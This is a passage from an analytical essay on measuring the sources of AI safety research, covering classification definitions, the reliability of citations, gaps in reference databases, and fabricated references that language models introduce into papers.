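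The remaining cause is Silva and Oduro's rule that work on the robustness of narrow vision models counts as reliability research. They chose their definition because companies' safety frameworks use it to decide which risks require action, and because they wanted to keep general improvements in reliability out of the safety count. The definition suits their question, which is whose harm counts as a safety problem. But the rule excludes many of the papers most likely to draw on computer vision, so a low figure for vision among the remaining papers would be weak evidence of how much vision has contributed to safety research.

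### The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers, matched by title. These make up 79% of Roytburg and Miller's papers from the conferences that both studies cover. The table gives the share of each group that Silva and Oduro's first model put in each of its four classes.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
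|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability (part of safety in their analysis) | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety includes robustness, uncertainty, verification and explainability, which explains why 31% of their safety papers ended up under reliability. It doesn't explain as easily why another 32%, about 600 papers, ended up under general machine learning. Silva and Oduro say those papers use safety vocabulary in a different sense, and give the example of conservative reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to stay close to behaviour it has data on.

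That example matters because reinforcement learning is one of the fields most likely to supply safety research. *Concrete Problems* lists safe exploration as one of its five problems, and a paper on cautious learning programs could reasonably be classified as safety research or not. Counting several hundred such papers as safety research would make reinforcement learning look like a much bigger source.

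The two collections of safety papers overlap, but neither contains the other, even though a broad definition ought to take in nearly everything that a narrow one does. The percentages in the table imply that only about 680 of the 3,172 papers that Silva and Oduro's first model classed as safety were also among the matched papers. Many of the others must be absent because Roytburg and Miller had no papers from NeurIPS or ICML in 2025, and matching by title will have missed a few. Roytburg and Miller's keyword filter probably excluded more, such as interpretability papers whose abstracts contained none of the 114 safety phrases.

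Agreement also depends on the conference. It was 97% at FAccT and 95% at AIES, which specialise in ethics, but only 37% at NeurIPS. The labels are therefore least dependable at NeurIPS, where a study of subfields would need them most because the conference publishes work from most of machine learning.

Changing the definition can reorder the subfields, and collecting more papers will not fix that. The practical solution is to count under both definitions and report both rankings. Silva and Oduro plan to release their data with the reliability class included, so anyone who prefers the broader definition can add that class back fairly easily.

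### The case for and against citations

Few of these studies used citations, which is odd if citations are the best record of borrowed ideas. Roytburg and Miller objected to the noise and direction of citations, citing Tahamtan and Bornmann's review of studies published between 2006 and 2018 on what citation counts measure. The Columbia students who mapped 200 papers worried about ambiguity and adjusting for papers' ages. The Tracker team raised no objection and left citations for later.

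Tracing sources requires knowing which field cites which, so the direction of citations is not an obstacle. Age is not an obstacle either, because tracing can rely on reference lists, which don't change as a paper ages. Even a study of the distance between two fields could report a citation ratio for each direction and compare the two. Noise and ambiguity are still serious objections to using citations.

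Co-authorship has a more basic defect for this purpose, because it can't show when someone borrowed an idea from strangers. Christiano and colleagues used Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula, for example, and their reference list shows this, but no co-authorship network of safety papers would. Shared authorship can also be ambiguous, and it produced the circular labels that inflated Roytburg and Miller's main result.

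References may not show the methods that researchers bring into a new field, as speech researchers did when they brought statistics into language processing. Following authors over time would show such moves, but that is different from counting who has written papers with whom.

On balance, the reasons for avoiding citations make sense in a study of collaboration but are weak in a study of where a field's ideas come from. How weak they are depends on what citations mean, which researchers have measured.

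### What authors use citations for

Most citations don't mean that the author used the cited work. *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015) examined 465 pairs of citing and cited papers in language processing. An expert judged whether the citing paper used or extended the cited one, or only compared results with it or listed it as related work. The citing paper used or extended the cited one in 14.6% of the pairs. A second expert agreed on 94% of the pairs they both judged, so the distinction is not hard for people who know the field. With a sample of this size, the true share probably lies between 11% and 18%.

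*Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) sorted 1,969 citations from the same field by purpose. An earlier version, *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), also separated citations that were essential to understanding the citing paper's contribution from those that only placed it in context.

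| Purpose of the citation | Number | Share essential to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gives background | 1,021 | 0% |
| Uses the work's data or methods | 365 | 98% |
| Compares or contrasts | 344 | 23% |
| Shows why the research is needed | 98 | 7% |
| Extends or continues earlier work | 73 | 92% |
| Suggests future research | 68 | 0% |

About 26% of the citations were essential. The real share of background citations is probably higher than in the table, because Jurgens and colleagues sought extra examples of the rare kinds, for instance by searching for sentences with the word "future".

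The gap between 26% and 15% is partly due to how the two studies counted citations. Jurgens and colleagues counted every mention in the text, whereas Valenzuela and colleagues counted each pair of papers once. Authors tend to mention a work more often if they rely on it, which raises the 26% figure. A citation database normally records each pair once, so 15% is the better estimate of how many of its links reflect that kind of reliance.

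Valenzuela and colleagues also tested which clues best identify the citations that a paper really used. They set each clue to catch 90% of the important citations, then checked what share of the citations it picked out were important. The number of mentions in each section of the paper did best, at 37%. Similarity between the two abstracts scored 14%, no better than picking citations at random. The sample is small, but the result counts against treating a map of wording as evidence of borrowing, since the cited works that most resembled a paper were no more likely to be the ones it used.

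None of this affects a ranking of subfields if authors use the works they cite equally often in every subfield. Suppose that safety papers make $T_j$ references to subfield $j$ and a smaller number, $T_k$, to subfield $k$, and that the shares recording real use are $u_j$ and $u_k$. The true order is the reverse of the apparent one when

$$u_j T_j < u_k T_k, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{u_j}{u_k} < \frac{T_k}{T_j}.$$

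In the earlier invented example of 2,500 references to computer vision and 2,000 to reinforcement learning, the threshold is 0.8, which is easy to cross. If authors used 12% of the vision papers they cited and 16% of the reinforcement learning papers, there would be 300 uses of vision papers and 320 of reinforcement learning papers, making reinforcement learning the larger source.

Rankings corrected for size can be more robust. In the same example, the observed-to-expected ratios were 0.71 for vision and 2.5 for reinforcement learning. That order would reverse only if references to vision were more than three and a half times as likely to reflect real use as references to reinforcement learning. Such a large difference would be surprising between two neighbouring parts of machine learning.

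Smaller differences are quite likely, though. *Concrete Problems* describes specific methods from reinforcement learning and statistics, but mentions H-infinity control only as seemingly related. If that is typical, a plain citation count overstates control theory's influence. Both studies of citation purpose cover only language processing, so they can't show how the shares of each purpose vary among the subfields that safety papers cite.

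Measuring the share of references that reflect real use would not take long. If the share is near 15%, labelling about 200 references per subfield would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. Five subfields would need about 1,000 labels, roughly twice as many as Valenzuela and colleagues collected.

The automatic classifiers of that period were only partly reliable. When Valenzuela and colleagues set theirs to find 90% of the important citations, about a third of the citations it picked were not important. Jurgens and colleagues had trouble with citations whose purpose is clear only from the surrounding text. In one paper, the sentence that cites an image database reads like background, and only the sentence before it shows that the paper's own data was built on that database. A current language model that reads the whole paper should do better, but someone would still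 have to check a sample by hand.

### References that databases lose

A citation map also depends on the database behind it. OpenAlex, the free database that Li and colleagues used, has large gaps. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found no references for 64% of its 271 million records. Some of those records, such as editorials and library guides, may never have had references, so the figure exaggerates the problem.

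Borrego and Urbano report a fairer comparison from Culbert and colleagues, which covers 16.8 million recent publications that appear in OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus. For these, OpenAlex held 586 million references, Web of Science 725 million and Scopus 727 million, so OpenAlex had about a fifth fewer, or about eight per publication. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) put the gap at a little over six per publication. It also found that OpenAlex does about as well as the others on references to works that the databases themselves index.

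Much of the loss therefore seems to involve references to works outside the index. Web of Science and Scopus keep such a reference as a bare entry, while OpenAlex drops it. OpenAlex can also miss a link between two works that are both in its index. In one of Borrego and Urbano's examples, it shows five of an article's nine references, although at least some of the missing works are indexed.

If every subfield lost a fifth of its references, the ranking would stay the same, but databases miss some kinds of work more than others. If a database indexed none of MIRI's publications, their share of the references in the institute's founding agenda would fall from 25% to zero, and every other source's share would rise by a third. Forum posts, company web pages and old books could also be missed. These gaps probably make safety research look less inward-looking and more dependent on mainstream machine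 learning than it is.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for Semantic Scholar, the database that Wahle and colleagues used. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the titles from 111 million references and found 95.1% of them at the first attempt. This partial check shows that most works that researchers cite are in at least one of the two databases. But a database can list two papers and still lack the link between them, so the 95.1% does not measure how many references are missing.

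There also seem to be no separate figures for preprints and conference papers, which matters because much safety research appears in those forms. The safest course is to take references from the papers themselves. Zhao and colleagues did this for 1.5 million arXiv preprints. They read the authors' own bibliography files for 61% of the preprints and used GROBID, a program that extracts references from PDFs, for the rest.

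Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found in *HalluCitation Matters* that GROBID often failed when a reference list ran over several pages, sometimes recovering only about ten references from a paper with 50. They avoided this by extracting the list's text before passing it to GROBID. In papers that list references alphabetically, a lost page mostly removes references whose authors' names come late in the alphabet. That has little to do with subfield, so the losses would mostly add noise to a ranking.

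### References that do not exist

Since 2023, authors who use language models to find literature have been citing papers that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of these references from the rise in the share of untraceable titles above its earlier level. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, and they estimated nearly 147,000 such references for 2025 across four collections of papers. Computer science was among the fields with higher rates.

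Conference papers also contain invented references. Sakai and colleagues found them in 20 papers from three major language processing conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers in 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the section on safety and alignment of language models was among those with a higher proportion of affected papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) found invented references in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

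The numbers are still tiny as a share of all references. *GhostCite* (2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences and confirmed 739 as invalid, or 0.03%. This is less than a tenth of the arXiv figure, partly because it averages over 2020 to 2025, when most of the papers had no such problem. *GhostCite* also counted only references that people had confirmed by hand, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess statistically.

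Most invented references would never appear on a citation map, because the papers they name are not in the database. Even if all of them did, they would make up only 39 of 10,000 references (0.39%), too few to close a gap of 500 references between vision and reinforcement learning. They could still distort the figure for a very small subfield expected to receive only 50 references.

A few nonexistent papers do get into databases, and some of the known cases concern safety research. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on bypassing chatbots' restrictions, supposedly from ACL 2024. Other researchers had cited it. Records of real papers also contain errors. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both left the first author off *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, a 2019 paper from OpenAI. *GhostCite* reports that 16 conference papers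 gave the same wrong title for AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust. A program that matches titles strictly would miss those 16 links and slightly undercount robustness research.

The larger risk comes from real references that a language model suggested. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references tend to credit prominent people. Where the named authors exist, they have 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also lean towards well-known researchers, though Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. If this pattern holds up, subfields with famous papers will gain references at the expense of others, and checking for fake titles won't reveal the shift.

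Models also give invalid references more often in some fields than in others. *GhostCite* asked 13 models, all released by September 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. On average, 29% of the references for language processing were invalid, compared with 80% for digital libraries. An author who asked for ten references in each of these two areas and deleted the fakes would keep about seven for language processing and two for digital libraries. Newer models may well do better, but papers written with the older ones are already in the literature.

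This kind of error could change a ranking because it favours some subfields over others. Reference lists from before 2023 are largely free of it and could serve as a baseline for later lists on the same safety topics. A sudden shift towards the most famous papers, strongest among authors who relied heavily on language models, would suggest that the models had changed the map.
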